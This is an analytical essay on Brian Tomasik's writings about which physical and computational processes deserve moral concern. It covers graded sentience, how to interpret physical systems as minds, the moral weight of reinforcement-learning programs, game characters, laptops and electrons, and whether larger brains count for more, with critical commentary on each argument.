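# Brian Tomasik on which computations matter morally and how to weight them

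## How Tomasik decides what counts as a mind

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, including suffering that may occur in insects and computer programs. He studied computer science at Swarthmore College and worked on search rankings at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. In 2013, according to his personal site, he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank that looks for ways to reduce suffering in the far future. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists him as an advisor to the center. Most of his writing is on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering.

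*Which Computations Do I Care About?* is the essay that deals most directly with which things have minds. Tomasik wrote most of it in 2013 and added a criticism of it in July 2016. He wrote two companion essays in the summer of 2014 and kept revising them until 2018. Another, on brain size, cites work from 2016, so he was still editing it then. He often says he has changed his mind or is undecided, so a sentence from 2013 may not reflect what he thought in 2016.

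### Consciousness as a category

Tomasik recalls in *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* that for about two years he thought a complete physical account of the brain would not explain why its activity feels like anything. The philosopher David Chalmers calls explaining this the hard problem of consciousness. Tomasik argued about it with his friend Carl Shulman in many long conversations and came to accept Shulman's view in the fall of 2009.

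On that view, brains and computers are both made of moving particles, and brains have no extra property that computers might lack. People apply the label "conscious" to some physical processes, much as they apply "table" to some objects. A wooden thing with four legs is a table, and so is a flat rock on a beach for someone who eats a picnic off it. Nobody expects to find a hidden fact inside the rock that settles whether it is a table.

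Adriano Mannino objected that he doesn't need a definition of this kind because he can simply point to the pain he sometimes feels. Tomasik answers that pointing works for electrons because they are all physically identical, but no two brains are. If "pain" means exactly what happens in Mannino's head, then nobody else has ever been in pain. If it means anything similar to that, someone has to specify which similarities count.

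Tomasik calls his position eliminativism in some essays and reductionism or panpsychism in others. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, from August 2014, he treats these as three wordings of one view. He compares consciousness to élan vital, the life force that biologists once posited. One can say that élan vital is just the properties of living things (reductionism), that the concept is too vague to keep (eliminativism), or that everything has a trace of it (panpsychism). He adds that he does not deny that consciousness exists.

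Tomasik's view can sound like a denial that consciousness exists. In *Consciousness Realism*, Magnus Vinding quotes his friend Tomasik as saying "We're not conscious but only think we are." Vinding objects that when someone is tortured, no outside observer's interpretation can change what it is like. Tomasik can accept part of this, since the activity in the victim's brain doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. But he denies that the word "agony" refers to a further fact beyond that activity. When people say they are certain of their own feelings, he replies that they are also certain that a table is holding up the plates in their kitchen, and "table" is still a human abstraction.

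The comparison with a table is too weak for Tomasik's purpose. Something is a table only to an observer, and the realist's point is that in the case of pain the observer is already there. Tomasik's better answer is that the brain produces the abstraction itself by representing its own states constantly and without effort, and that this is why feeling seems more basic than any other concept. He and Vinding disagree about whether this explains the feeling or only the belief that there is one.

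Tomasik thinks the question of whether an insect can suffer has two parts. The first is whether insects model their own reactions to harm or just receive the signals, with no higher-level grasp of what is going on. This is a factual question that anatomy and experiment can answer, at least in principle. The second is a choice about which of those processes to count as suffering. He compares this to "justice". People can measure how just a society is once they agree on a definition, but much of the argument is about the definition.

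Tomasik uses "conscious emotion" to mean whatever physical operations he cares about morally. This makes "conscious emotions matter" true by definition, so it can't help anyone decide what to care about. That decision requires reasons for caring about one process and not another. He thinks there are limits on what we can reasonably choose. Most people, he says, feel bound to give similar concern to two things that differ only in trivial ways, and in many of his arguments he tries to show that some difference, such as carbon versus silicon, is trivial. When a friend complained that concern for certain particle movements is arbitrary, he agreed, but asked why caring about a special "pain particle", if one existed, would be less arbitrary.

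In making these choices he leans on functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, whatever it is made of. Tomasik, who holds that physics is all there is, uses functionalism to decide how far to extend moral concern, whereas philosophers usually offer it as a theory of what minds are.

### Being unable to tell which mind you are

Under Tomasik's first test, the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. He draws the test from a case in which doctors put you to sleep and copy your body atom for atom. When you wake up, you cannot know whether you are the original until someone tells you.

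It sounds harmless, and he uses it to reach conclusions that he has some trouble accepting himself. He begins with a thought experiment of Chalmers's. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly what the neurons did. Your thinking and behaviour stay the same throughout, and if the surgeons worked while you slept you would wake up unable to say which kind of neuron you had. So the material does not matter. Nor, probably, does the medium that stores your memories, which could be a disk or even scribbles on paper if your brain could read them fast enough. (He flags the assumption that the way neurons store memory is no part of consciousness.)

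Next he replaces the light you see with electrical impulses that carry the same data to the optic nerve. He then does the same for sound and smell, and then for signals from the skin and organs. You still cannot tell the difference, so he concludes that a mind in a simulated world counts as much as the same mind in a real one.

Tomasik hesitates over whether a physics simulation of your body would contain a mind. Such a program stores the position of every proton, neutron and electron in your body as a long list of numbers, then repeatedly computes the list for the next instant. Although the program seems to do only arithmetic, he argues that real physics also consists of many small, mindless updates, and that a mind appears in them only when one looks at a large enough scale, as a picture appears in a page of typed characters. Anyone who can find the pattern in the brain can therefore find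 it in the numbers. He thinks the case matters little in practice, since simulating a body particle by particle takes so much computation that almost nobody will do it. But a similar argument gives minds in software the same standing as minds built directly in hardware, and he is "still not totally sure" about that.

Tomasik points out that in all these cases the test assumes both minds being compared are already *you*. Few people would dispute this in the silicon case, but in the physics case it is exactly what is in doubt, so the squinting argument has to establish it before the test applies.

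In a note of July 2016, he takes this further and asks what it means to distinguish oneself from another mind. If it means saying so correctly, then a Windows computer passes when it prints that it is not running a Mac operating system, and a person who has lost their speech to a stroke fails. The person could press a button instead, but some people cannot move either. He also asks how detailed a copy must be to count as a version of you. A computer model of your brain may leave out the quantum mechanics of its atoms, and a cruder one may leave out the neurons and keep only your general behaviour. The natural answer is that a copy counts if it is indistinguishable from you, but this is circular, because he was trying to define what "indistinguishable" means. He calls the criterion "slightly inadequate". The problem seems more serious than that, because the test was supposed to show which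 physical details are irrelevant, and using it now requires deciding beforehand which details are relevant.

### Minds unlike one's own

Even if the first test worked, it would cover very few beings. Tomasik can tell himself apart from you by checking whether he remembers some obscure fact from his childhood, and from a farmer in rural Mexico by checking whether he can do integral calculus. You and the farmer obviously still matter, so he adds the Criterion of Conscious Feeling, under which a being counts if it can reflect, explicitly or implicitly, on what its emotions feel like, and the emotions themselves are what is good or bad.

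This test excludes dolls and actors feigning injury, because they have no such feelings. Under it, intelligence matters only where it changes the feeling. If a contented pig runs nearly the same algorithm for satisfaction as Socrates, the two have comparable worth as far as that algorithm is concerned. Similarly, having read the last Harry Potter book matters only through the emotions it caused.

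The criterion's breadth depends on the word "implicitly", which Tomasik includes so as not to exclude infants and animals without language. He thinks recognising oneself in a mirror might be roughly sufficient evidence in animals alive today, but it can't be necessary, since dogs fail the test, perhaps because they recognise themselves by scent. He would not rule out crustaceans, insects or worms. He mostly rules out the feature that programmers call "reflection", by which a program inspects its own code, and he is "pretty sure" that he cares about a thermostat either not at all or extremely little. The criterion's wording doesn't draw these distinctions. A thermostat registers its own state and acts on it but lacks most of the other processes that go on in a person, which is why Tomasik treats sentience as a matter of degree.

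### The giant lookup table

Both tests put weight on what happens inside a system, and Tomasik illustrates why with a hypothetical robot that runs on an enormous table. For every possible history of events, the table lists what a certain person would do next. The robot finds the row that matches events so far and performs the listed action. It sheds tears when insulted, and nobody could tell it from the person in conversation.

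In 2013 Tomasik thought such a robot was probably not conscious, because it looks up the answer in a table without doing the processing that leads a person to it. He wrote, "What matters is the journey, not the destination." He also compared the table to a bad scientific model that fits all the data only because someone has written all the data into it.

The case is awkward for his first test because the robot would insist that it was you and that it could not tell the difference. Tomasik replies that the table contains no "you" that could fail to tell the difference. He could paint "I feel indistinguishable from you" on a rock, and the rock would not become you. This is a reasonable reply, but it relies on a judgment about which processing counts rather than on the test, and he concedes that this judgment may not be "carving nature at its joints".

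Tomasik argues that engineers could replace the unconscious parts of a brain, for example by swapping a neural network for decision trees, provided the conscious parts received the same inputs. But he also holds that no sharp boundary separates the conscious parts from the rest, which raises the question of why engineers couldn't replace every part, one after another, until only a lookup table is left. He answers that the algorithm matters more the closer it is to the core of conscious processing, so he is "almost completely indifferent" to swaps at the edges but does care about those in the middle. This gives him a reason to object to replacing everything, but it also implies that even the early swaps involve some moral loss.

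By July 2014, Tomasik had softened his view of the lookup table, writing in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* that it has a consciousness of a "shallower kind" than a human's. He still insists that functionalism is not behaviourism, the doctrine that outward behaviour is all there is to having a mind. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, agrees with him on this, though they disagree about a good deal else. In *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), Muehlhauser says he would not care about a lookup-table imitation of a brain even if it took far more computing steps than the brain did.

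### The wall that runs every program

If inner processing matters, we need a way to tell which processing a physical system performs. The philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern among its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including whichever one the brain runs. Hilary Putnam argued for a similar theorem, that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. If these claims are right, and running the right program is enough for a mind, then rocks have minds and your brain has every possible mind.

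In *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, Tomasik describes a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, that uses three squares of tape. Five numbers describe the machine at any moment: the contents of the three squares, its internal state, and the position of its reading head. Tomasik matches these numbers to the positions of five gas molecules at three instants. He stipulates, for example, that the third molecule's exact position at one instant means that the third square holds a 0, and he does the same for every other molecule and instant. Under this interpretation the gas has run the program, but the match between them comes entirely from the stipulations.

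Tomasik accepts that no reading of the gas, or of a brain, is the uniquely correct one. He proposes to use all of them at once and weight them. An interpretation i reads a physical system p as a computation c(p,i). Let V be the moral value of a computation and w the weight of the interpretation, with the weights for any one system adding up to 1. Then, summing over all interpretations,

moral value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i))

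Tomasik gives almost no weight to strained interpretations, such as the one of the gas. He points out that the same problem arises with tables, since one can imagine a table carved out of any large enough block of matter, yet nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape.

Everything then depends on the weight w, so "simple" or "natural" needs a definition that doesn't presuppose which readings should get the most weight. Tomasik's first candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, here the length K of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical system into a description of the computation. He suggests weights proportional to 2 to the power of −K. This definition doesn't refer to minds, so it isn't circular, but K depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes K by at most a fixed amount, but a change of 20 bits changes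 a weight by a factor of about a million.

Tomasik himself raises a worse problem, which is that the simplest readings of a physical process treat it as running a trivial computation. If we call everything before noon state A and everything after it state B, then any physical process reliably runs a two-state machine. Such readings would get most of the weight. Tomasik leaves open whether their value V is so low that this causes no problem, or whether they dominate ethics because they are everywhere.

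He also tries Bayes' theorem, asking which computation, under which interpretation, most probably generated the system:

P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) × P(c,i)

The first factor favours detailed computations and the second favours simple ones. Given enough data, the computation that does best on both together may simply be the laws of physics, because scientists choose physical theories by the same standard. That would put Tomasik "back to square one", when one might hope for a computation somewhere in between, at the level of thoughts and aims.

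An earlier version, in the 2013 essay, is circular. In that version, an interpretation scores well if it is common across the multiverse. Tomasik's example is a video-game character that runs away when shot. Interpreting the character as fleeing pain scores better than interpreting it as loving bullets and running to space them out and savour each one, because, he says, creatures that flee from rewards are rare compared with creatures that flee from pain. But to count either kind, one must already have decided what each creature is fleeing from.

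Tomasik's argument is stronger when he asks whether an interpretation can stay consistent over time. Suppose a program repeats an action after receiving the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, but stops after 1111, 1011 and 1000. The simplest interpretation is that a leading 1 marks a negative number and the last three signals are punishments. Someone could still call all six signals rewards, but would need a more complicated explanation of why the program stopped.

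Chalmers would exclude the wall for a different reason. He holds that a real implementation must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives, and the wall can't. Tomasik gives this ability some weight but doesn't require it. If we run a program that Chalmers would call conscious on one input, then delete every branch that input never reaches, the trimmed program performs roughly the same operations on that input as before. It seems odd that deleting unused code should make the program less conscious.

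His most persuasive criterion is prediction. If a model of a dog's brain shows thirst signals, we can expect the dog to head for its water bowl. If someone finds the same signals in a wall through a clever mapping, we learn nothing about where the wall's molecules will go next. The criterion is not circular, and it excludes Searle's wall. It does not determine how detailed the description of the dog should be, since describing every atom would let us predict still more. Tomasik answers that we choose the level of detail, just as we choose what to care about. This is consistent with his premise, but a realist such as Vinding will take it as a reason to reject that premise.

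### A brain and its emulation

Tomasik's view of uploading, the copying of a person's brain into software, depends on the level of detail. His first test seems to imply that the copy deserves equal weight if it cannot tell that it is a copy. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, however, he writes that it is "not wrong" to give a biological brain and its emulation unequal weight.

Tomasik starts from Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. He mostly sides with functionalists, who hold that the storm does drench the simulated people in it. But an emulation that goes down only to the level of neurons leaves out much of what a living brain does, such as pumping ions and transcribing genes. If those processes matter even slightly, the living brain contains more to value. One can't reply that the two have identical felt experiences, because in his view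 there is no separate realm of experience in which to compare them, only two physical processes that share the algorithms he thinks important.

This contradicts the criterion as Tomasik stated it in 2013, but it fits the form that remains after his 2016 critique. That form gives equal weight to every version of your brain but leaves open how much detail something needs to count as a version. He allows that people who say an upload "wouldn't be fully me" are right in a sense, since it would lack the brain's finer workings, and that each person can choose how much those workings matter.

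Tomasik doesn't always count physical activity below the level of the algorithm toward a mind's value. In his essay on brain size, he suggests that moving ions might add value. Elsewhere in the essay, he compares a computer built of Lego with a nanoscale machine performing the same operations. His intuition is that they matter about equally because they execute the same algorithm, even though the Lego machine has far more going on below that level. To hold both views, he would need to explain why moving ions might add to a mind's value when moving bricks does not, and he doesn't.

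## Why he thinks sentience comes in degrees

Tomasik allows that a copy of a brain may matter less than the original because the copy leaves things out. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?* he extends this idea by removing parts of a mind until almost nothing remains.

### Taking a mind apart

Tomasik argues for graded sentience, the view that systems are sentient to different degrees, with no sharp line between those that are sentient and those that are not. He imagines removing capacities from a human brain one at a time. A person who loses language, for example, has lost a great deal, but their pain still matters. After enough removals, what remains is about as important as a rock. If no single removal took away all the value, he argues, then the value must lie in many features together, and a being with only some of those features has some of the value. He adds that the features may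 interact, so nobody has to value each one separately.

The argument depends on there being no critical step at which the value disappears, and Tomasik says only that there doesn't seem to be one. Removing language is an easy case for him, but many people would say that removing the capacity to find anything unpleasant would end suffering all at once, whatever else the brain could still do. Someone who had removed only a car's radio, back seats and roof might conclude that driving depends a little on every part, because they hadn't yet removed the engine. Tomasik needs to show that no capacity is essential to sentience in the way an engine is essential to driving.

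He also describes the stripped mind as "almost totally unimportant". His argument depends on the word "almost", because if the rock at the end were worth exactly nothing, some step would have to take the mind from a little value to none.

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues from biology that sentience comes in degrees. He notes that animal brains form a continuum of complexity, and that neuroscientists have found no species at which brains suddenly begin to work differently. He therefore finds it implausible that consciousness resembles a phase transition, like water turning to ice. If sentience had appeared abruptly at one point in evolution, two completely unconscious parents would have had a child who grew up fully conscious, although the child's brain barely differed from theirs.

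The story of the parents shows only that the cause would have been small, and small causes can have large effects, as when a small drop in temperature freezes water. Tomasik's better point is that slight changes in a brain's structure rarely transform how it operates, so a jump between one generation and the next is unlikely. Sentience could still rise rapidly over many generations, which he can accept. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* he writes that our valuations can be "very steep" provided they have no breaks.

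General anaesthesia is a harder case for his view, because a person under it seems to go from conscious to unconscious, and he admits that the difference looks "pretty binary". He hesitates to call such a patient partly conscious, but he wonders whether the drugs block only the levels of the brain that could report and remember pain, "while the lower levels are still in intense agony". As evidence that memory can mislead us, he cites a 2007 survey of German doctors about the sedative midazolam. During endoscopies, patients moaned, sometimes screamed, and fought hard enough that staff had to hold them down, yet most remembered nothing afterwards. But those patients were plainly reacting to pain, so the survey shows that people can forget suffering without showing that a deeply anaesthetised brain suffers.

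One can also reject graded sentience from the start. The philosopher Alexander Pruss writes on his blog that if physicalism is true, life is very fuzzy, "in a way in which consciousness should not be". Tomasik also compares consciousness to life, but he thinks both have fuzzy borders. Viruses, for example, have genes and evolve but have no cells or metabolism of their own, and biologists disagree about whether they are alive. Anyone who agrees with Tomasik that "conscious" is a label for certain physical processes should expect borderline cases, but a realist who thinks it names a further fact has no reason to.

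### Bells and whistles

Tomasik uses Carl Shulman's phrase "bells and whistles" for the added capacities that make a bare algorithm seem more like a mind deserving concern. He writes two short pieces of code that lack these capacities to show why they matter.

The first is an object with a "mood" variable. It chooses to smile if the mood is "happy" and to cry if the mood is "sad". Someone who thinks consciousness is noticing one's own emotions and acting on them would have to call this object conscious. But the computer is only checking a property to choose between two outcomes, and inanimate things do that all the time. A physical object sinks or floats depending on its density. An atom absorbs a photon if the photon's energy matches the gap between two energy levels, and physicists then call one of the atom's electrons "excited".

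Perhaps conscious beings also imagine what would happen if they acted. Tomasik's second example is a program that learns by reinforcement, repeating whatever brings reward and avoiding whatever brings punishment. It keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest number. Tomasik then changes the code so that the program calls a function named ImagineTakingAction instead of reading the number directly. The function looks up the same number in the same table and returns it as the "predicted outcome". The program now "imagines" every action before choosing, but it behaves the same as before.

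The mood example is the better of the two because the object checks its own state. The learning program only has a function whose name overstates what it does, and a critic can say that it simulates nothing. Tomasik replies that "imagining" covers a loose family of processes, and that we care more about them as they become more complex.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Tomasik's 2014 paper describes a robot that senses light, temperature and its own energy level, works out which of them is furthest from its usual reward, and broadcasts that one to the rest of its program. The robot then adjusts its behaviour and keeps a log from which it can answer questions. Tomasik thinks it is marginally sentient, though nowhere near as sentient as a human. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), which he also mentions,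 found that many scientific theories of consciousness would count a network of fewer than ten neurons as conscious. The paper treated this as absurd and concluded that the theories must be missing something, whereas Tomasik concludes that such a network has a very low degree of consciousness.

Both conclusions fit the examples. The code is good evidence that no simple definition captures what people value in a mind. But it doesn't show whether the mood-checking object has a tiny amount of sentience or none, since sentience might require several features together.

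Tomasik sketches how a person might combine many features into one judgment by adding up points. In his example, being human gets 2 points, desires 1.5, intelligence 1, eyes 0.7, the ability to scream 0.5 and reinforcement learning 0.3, and other features could be added. He offers these weights, without defending them, as ones that somebody might have. A human gets 6 points from these six features, and a program that does nothing but reinforcement learning gets 0.3. A plain sum ignores the interactions between features that he allows for, because learning adds 0.3 whether it happens in a person or in a program that does nothing else.

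He also says he is "just making up numbers" when he suggests that a dog may count for at least half as much as a human, a chicken for at least a quarter as much, and an insect for at least 1/150. He wants to show that his concern declines much more gradually than that of people who dismiss animals, and that it depends on the brain rather than the species. Tomasik cites an estimate that there are 10^19 insects. At 1/150 each, they would count for as much as about 7 × 10^16 people, roughly eight million times the number of people alive.

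### Learning programs, game characters and laptops

In a 2014 paper, Tomasik applies the graded view to reinforcement-learning programs. He argues that these programs run simplified versions of operations found in animal brains, and that these operations are relevant to how well a creature's life goes. He concludes that the programs deserve a very small but nonzero amount of concern.

The resemblance to brains is closest in how the programs learn from surprise. A common method computes an error

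δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards the program expected from its previous situation and expects from its new one, and γ discounts the future. Bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow the same pattern. Tomasik points out that dopamine is not pleasure, however. In a trained animal it spikes at the cue that announces food, while most of the pleasure comes from eating. He suggests that liking may correspond to r and learning to δ.

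A blogger objected in *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* (2016) that Tomasik gives too little weight to the point that pleasure and pain don't depend strongly on what one expected, so a creature can feel them without learning anything. Tomasik accepts that learning isn't required. He would still care about an elderly woman whose brain could no longer update its estimates of which actions are rewarding. But if learning isn't required, a program's ability to learn is weaker evidence that it feels anything. Many other systems that pursue goals without learning also become candidates for sentience, and he mentions route planners, database software and even proteins, which fold to minimise energy.

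It is also unclear which of these programs suffer. One program balances a pole and receives a reward of 0 at each step until the pole falls, when it receives −1. A programmer could add 10 to every reward, making them 10 and 9. If the program runs for a fixed time, its best strategy stays the same, so it seems absurd that this change would turn a miserable life into a happy one. Tomasik considers whether suffering differs from happiness in that it involves avoiding things rather than seeking them, but one can describe the program as either seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

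He guesses that a fruit fly, with 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more per update than a learning program does. He says he made that number up too. Since a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He was writing about the programs of 2014 and expected the issue to grow as programs became more sophisticated.

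Someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing can reach a similar conclusion by using probabilities instead of degrees. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of being fully sentient has the same expected weight as one that is one-millionth sentient. If scientists ever settled the question, the program's weight would differ between the two views, because the chance could then fall to zero.

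The paper inspired Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike, Mayank Daswani and others to found People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners. Tomasik had used that name in the paper for an imaginary charity that would struggle to raise money. In 2021, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Ezra Klein that an agent receiving negative rewards might be "feeling pain to some very limited degree", and that running millions or billions of copies would be a real moral hazard. His remark appears in *Key questions about artificial sentience*, a post on the EA Forum.

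Tomasik gives most video-game characters even less weight. In an interview in Hot Air's *This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral* (2014), he compares a Goomba, a Super Mario enemy that walks back and forth, to a bouncing object. Characters that plan and try to avoid injury rank higher. In *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?*, he writes that if human sentience is a boulder, a present-day character's might be a grain of sand. He thinks such characters may be comparable to plants, and a few elaborate ones may approach the simplest insects.

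Tomasik thinks the character can suffer badly by its own standards even though its moral weight is low. This matters when applying the view that mild pains never add up to torture, since some people who hold it ignore any pain below a threshold T. Tomasik first compares T with S, how badly a being suffers by its own standards, and then multiplies S by the being's moral weight. Suppose T is 10 and a character with a weight of one-millionth suffers at level 90 when shot. Its suffering passes the threshold and adds 0.00009 to the total. If we multiplied first, the result would fall far below the threshold, and no number of dying characters would ever count. Tomasik chooses this order because he thinks pain has no absolute size that we could compare across minds. He says the character's low weight reflects his own "prejudice to care more about complex and intelligent things".

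Tomasik (2014) extends the argument to ordinary computers in *Why Your Laptop May Be Marginally Sentient*. An operating system divides processor time among programs, somewhat as a brain divides its attention, and the Windows Task Manager keeps a crude summary of where the time goes. This resembles Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Tomasik suggests that computers are probably the most sentient things in a house after people, pets and insects, ahead of plants. But he cautions that engineers can make a machine seem more sentient than it is, and that animals, as our relatives, are more likely than computers to share any crucial ingredient of sentience that scientists have missed.

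Some of his parallels rely on words that suggest far more than the machines actually do, a problem he identified himself in the case of ImagineTakingAction. Computers "sleep", catch "viruses" and "shake hands" over a network. The parallel with attention still holds when described more plainly, but several of the others don't.

In 2016 he proposed roughly quantifying such comparisons by dividing a program's size, in lines of code or steps, by the size of a program that reproduced general intelligence in a brain-like way. Lines of code are a poor guide. By his figures, Rome 2 has 3,000,000 lines and Quake II has 136,000, so Rome 2 would score 22 times as high, although only a tiny fraction of a game's code controls its characters. Tomasik warns that some powerful algorithms are very short and that programmers can pad trivial ones endlessly. Counting steps gives repetitive programs higher scores,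 and would give a high score to an enormous lookup table that took many steps to find each answer.

### Complexity and feeling

Tomasik makes two conflicting claims in his 2013 essay. He first writes that only "hedonically valenced" computations matter, meaning those that feel good or bad, and that we could remove the rest of a brain without caring about it any less, so long as it stayed conscious. He later says that a mind loses value as it loses its less essential abilities. But the capacity for language is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, so if removing it lowers a mind's value, something other than good and bad feeling matters.

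In his essay on game characters, Tomasik distinguishes how intense an experience is from how rich it is, which may reconcile the two claims. He thinks human pain is no more intense than a bee's, but that more processes in a human brain respond to it. He compares a small community in mourning with a nation in mourning, where the grief is more widespread but no stronger. On this account, a capacity such as language adds value when it is involved in the suffering, for example by letting a patient dread tomorrow's treatment. Knowledge that plays no part in the suffering, such as how a novel ends, does not add value.

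This preserves most of his view, but he has to give up the idea that we could strip away everything else without losing anything that matters. He seems to have given it up by 2014, when he guesses in his paper on learning programs that we would care less about liking "if it happened in isolation without a broader context".

The case for laptops is also weaker if complexity matters only as part of good or bad feeling. Their memory and multitasking should then add very little, since Tomasik admits that it isn't clear what a computer wants or what would make it suffer. He considers laptops less emotional than humans but not wholly unemotional, and compares the sudden slowdown when memory fills up to a change of mood. That seems weak support for ranking them above plants, which at least react against damage.

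### Whether an electron counts

In their 2016 conversation, Tomasik and Luke Muehlhauser agreed that no sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, but they disagreed about whether some systems have no consciousness at all. Muehlhauser thinks a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious to any degree. Tomasik thinks each feature makes a system fit the concept "conscious" better, and that everything fits it to some degree.

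Tomasik pictures every possible thing as a point in a space where similar things lie close together. The things we call conscious form a cluster. Everything else lies at a finite distance from the cluster's centre, so if a thing's fit with the concept is the inverse of its distance, nothing has a fit of zero. In an example from Open Philanthropy's notes, a human fits "conscious" at 99% and an electron at around 0.01%. Similarly, a turtle might be 0.1% mammal.

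Muehlhauser replied that nobody uses other concepts this way. Sea slugs, for example, are only finitely far from the concept of contemporary Ukrainian brutalist architecture, but it would be odd to tell someone who loves that architecture that sea slugs are Ukrainian brutalist architecture "at least a little bit" and therefore deserve a little affection. He called Tomasik's position an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

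Tomasik conceded the point about ordinary speech, but he thinks remote cases matter to an agent that tries to maximise something. A machine that maximises the number of tables must decide how far an electron counts as a table. If it counts at all, enough electrons are worth more to the machine than one table. Likewise, someone trying to maximise Ukrainian brutalism might favour sea slugs if there were enough of them.

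This explains why a tiny weight would be important, but it gives no reason to think that the weight is above zero. The machine could count electrons as zero tables. An electron's finite distance from the centre of the cluster doesn't show that its weight is above zero either. Weight could fall in a straight line from 1 at the centre to 0 at some distance R, and stay at 0 beyond that. This rule meets Tomasik's demand for continuity, yet it gives no weight to an electron outside R. Tomasik comes close to granting this in reply to Augustine Lee, who observed that a car can drive although a steering wheel alone has no "drive"-ness. Tomasik called the point valid and said that how widely we apply the word "conscious" depends on our ethical sentiments.

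The choice matters because there are about 10^80 electrons in the universe. If a human has a moral weight of 1 and an electron has a weight of w, the electrons have a total weight of 10^80 × w. There are roughly 10^10 people, so electrons outweigh humanity whenever w is more than 10^−70. At w = 10^−60, they count for as much as 10^20 people. Tomasik has no estimate for w. At 10^−100, the electrons in our universe would be negligible, but with any fixed weight above zero, electrons would outweigh humanity if there were enough of them.

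A cutoff would solve the problem by setting the weight of very simple things to zero, and Tomasik's view might then agree with Muehlhauser's in practice. Making weight fall faster as systems get smaller could also work. A human brain contains very roughly 10^27 electrons. If weight were proportional to size, each electron would get 10^−27 of a person's weight, and all the electrons in the observable universe would together weigh as much as 10^53 people. If weight were proportional to the square of size, the total would still be 10^26 people. If it were proportional to the cube, the total would be a tenth of one person.

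A curve that steep would give insects very little weight. A fruit fly has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so under a cube rule for neurons it would get a weight of 10^−18, and all the world's insects together would matter about as much as ten people. Tomasik's guess of 1/150 is far higher. To give insects substantial weight but electrons almost none, he needs a curve that falls gently among animals and then drops sharply somewhere below them. A sharper drop would bring his view closer to Muehlhauser's.

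Tomasik told Muehlhauser that he dislikes the idea of suffering in fundamental physics dominating his moral concerns, and that part of him would like to care only about, say, complex vertebrates. He has not settled on a weighting curve, and he lets several views influence what he does, in something like a moral parliament.

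## Whether a bigger brain counts for more

Tomasik is "genuinely undecided" about whether a bigger brain counts for more, and he ranks this among his biggest moral uncertainties. Size weighting gives more moral weight to bigger or more complex brains, and its strictest form makes weight proportional to the number of neurons. Equality weighting gives every organism the same weight for comparable suffering, so a mouse in pain counts as much as a whale in similar pain. He thinks neither strict proportionality nor strict equality is quite right. He may end up caring about both size and individuality, an idea he develops in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*.

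Tomasik admits that his essay on brain size mixes up size and complexity "in a messy way". Animals with bigger brains usually have more complex ones, but a brain can be big because it does many kinds of things or because it repeats the same circuit many times. Most of the arguments apply to only one of these cases.

In *Sentience and brain size*, a post on the Felicifia forum, Tomasik (2009) found it surprising that sentience might increase with brain size, because consciousness felt to him either on or off. He later came to see this feeling as a source of bias. He writes that if consciousness is a collection of processes, treating all conscious minds as equal is "almost obviously untenable", and the remaining question is whether size matters a little or a lot. He also suspects a bias in the other direction, because life is much easier for people who don't have to worry about insects.

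### Adding to a brain and dividing it

Robert Wiblin proposed a simple argument for weighting by brain size. He compares a Mouse with a Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery, so it can do everything the Mouse can and more. Surely, he argues, the extra abilities count for something. This agrees with Tomasik's view that extra features add value, but it supports weighting by complexity more than by size, and it doesn't show how much more Mouse+ matters.

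In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a case that involves size alone. A computer made of copper wires is running a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through the middle of every wire and component. No current was crossing the middle, so the signals continue as before, but there are now two complete computers running the same program. A supporter of size weighting can argue that such a slight change creates no new experience. If so, each half must be worth half as much as the original, and a computer with thicker wires must be worth more.

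Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that the insulator turns one mind into two. Before the sheet went in, current could have avoided a blockage in the upper half of a wire by flowing through the lower half. Afterwards it can't, and each half could respond separately to different inputs. On this view, the thickness of the wires never mattered. Tomasik is inclined to agree. He writes in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that there is no "law of conservation of consciousness", so dividing a mind can increase the total amount of consciousness.

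The case is also a problem for equality weighting, which requires counting minds in order to treat them equally. Bostrom thinks that if the insulator lets some signals across at random, there may be a fractional quantity of experience, between one mind's worth and two. Tomasik finds similar puzzles in conjoined twins, ant colonies and slime moulds, whose cells gather into one body when food is scarce and separate when they find some. Size weighting doesn't require counting minds. Equality weighting can allow for fractions of an individual, but then someone has to decide to what extent two ants from the same colony are one creature.

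Tomasik also imagines a mad scientist who moves half of your brain into a dead body and rewires both halves until two people can live independently, though less capably than you did. The law would give them two votes. He suspects that most people would also give the pair more moral concern than they gave you, though perhaps not twice as much. If moral weight were strictly proportional to brain size, the two together would count for the same as you did. The case doesn't isolate the effect of brain size, however, because the second person also has a separate body and social life, and people may be responding to those.

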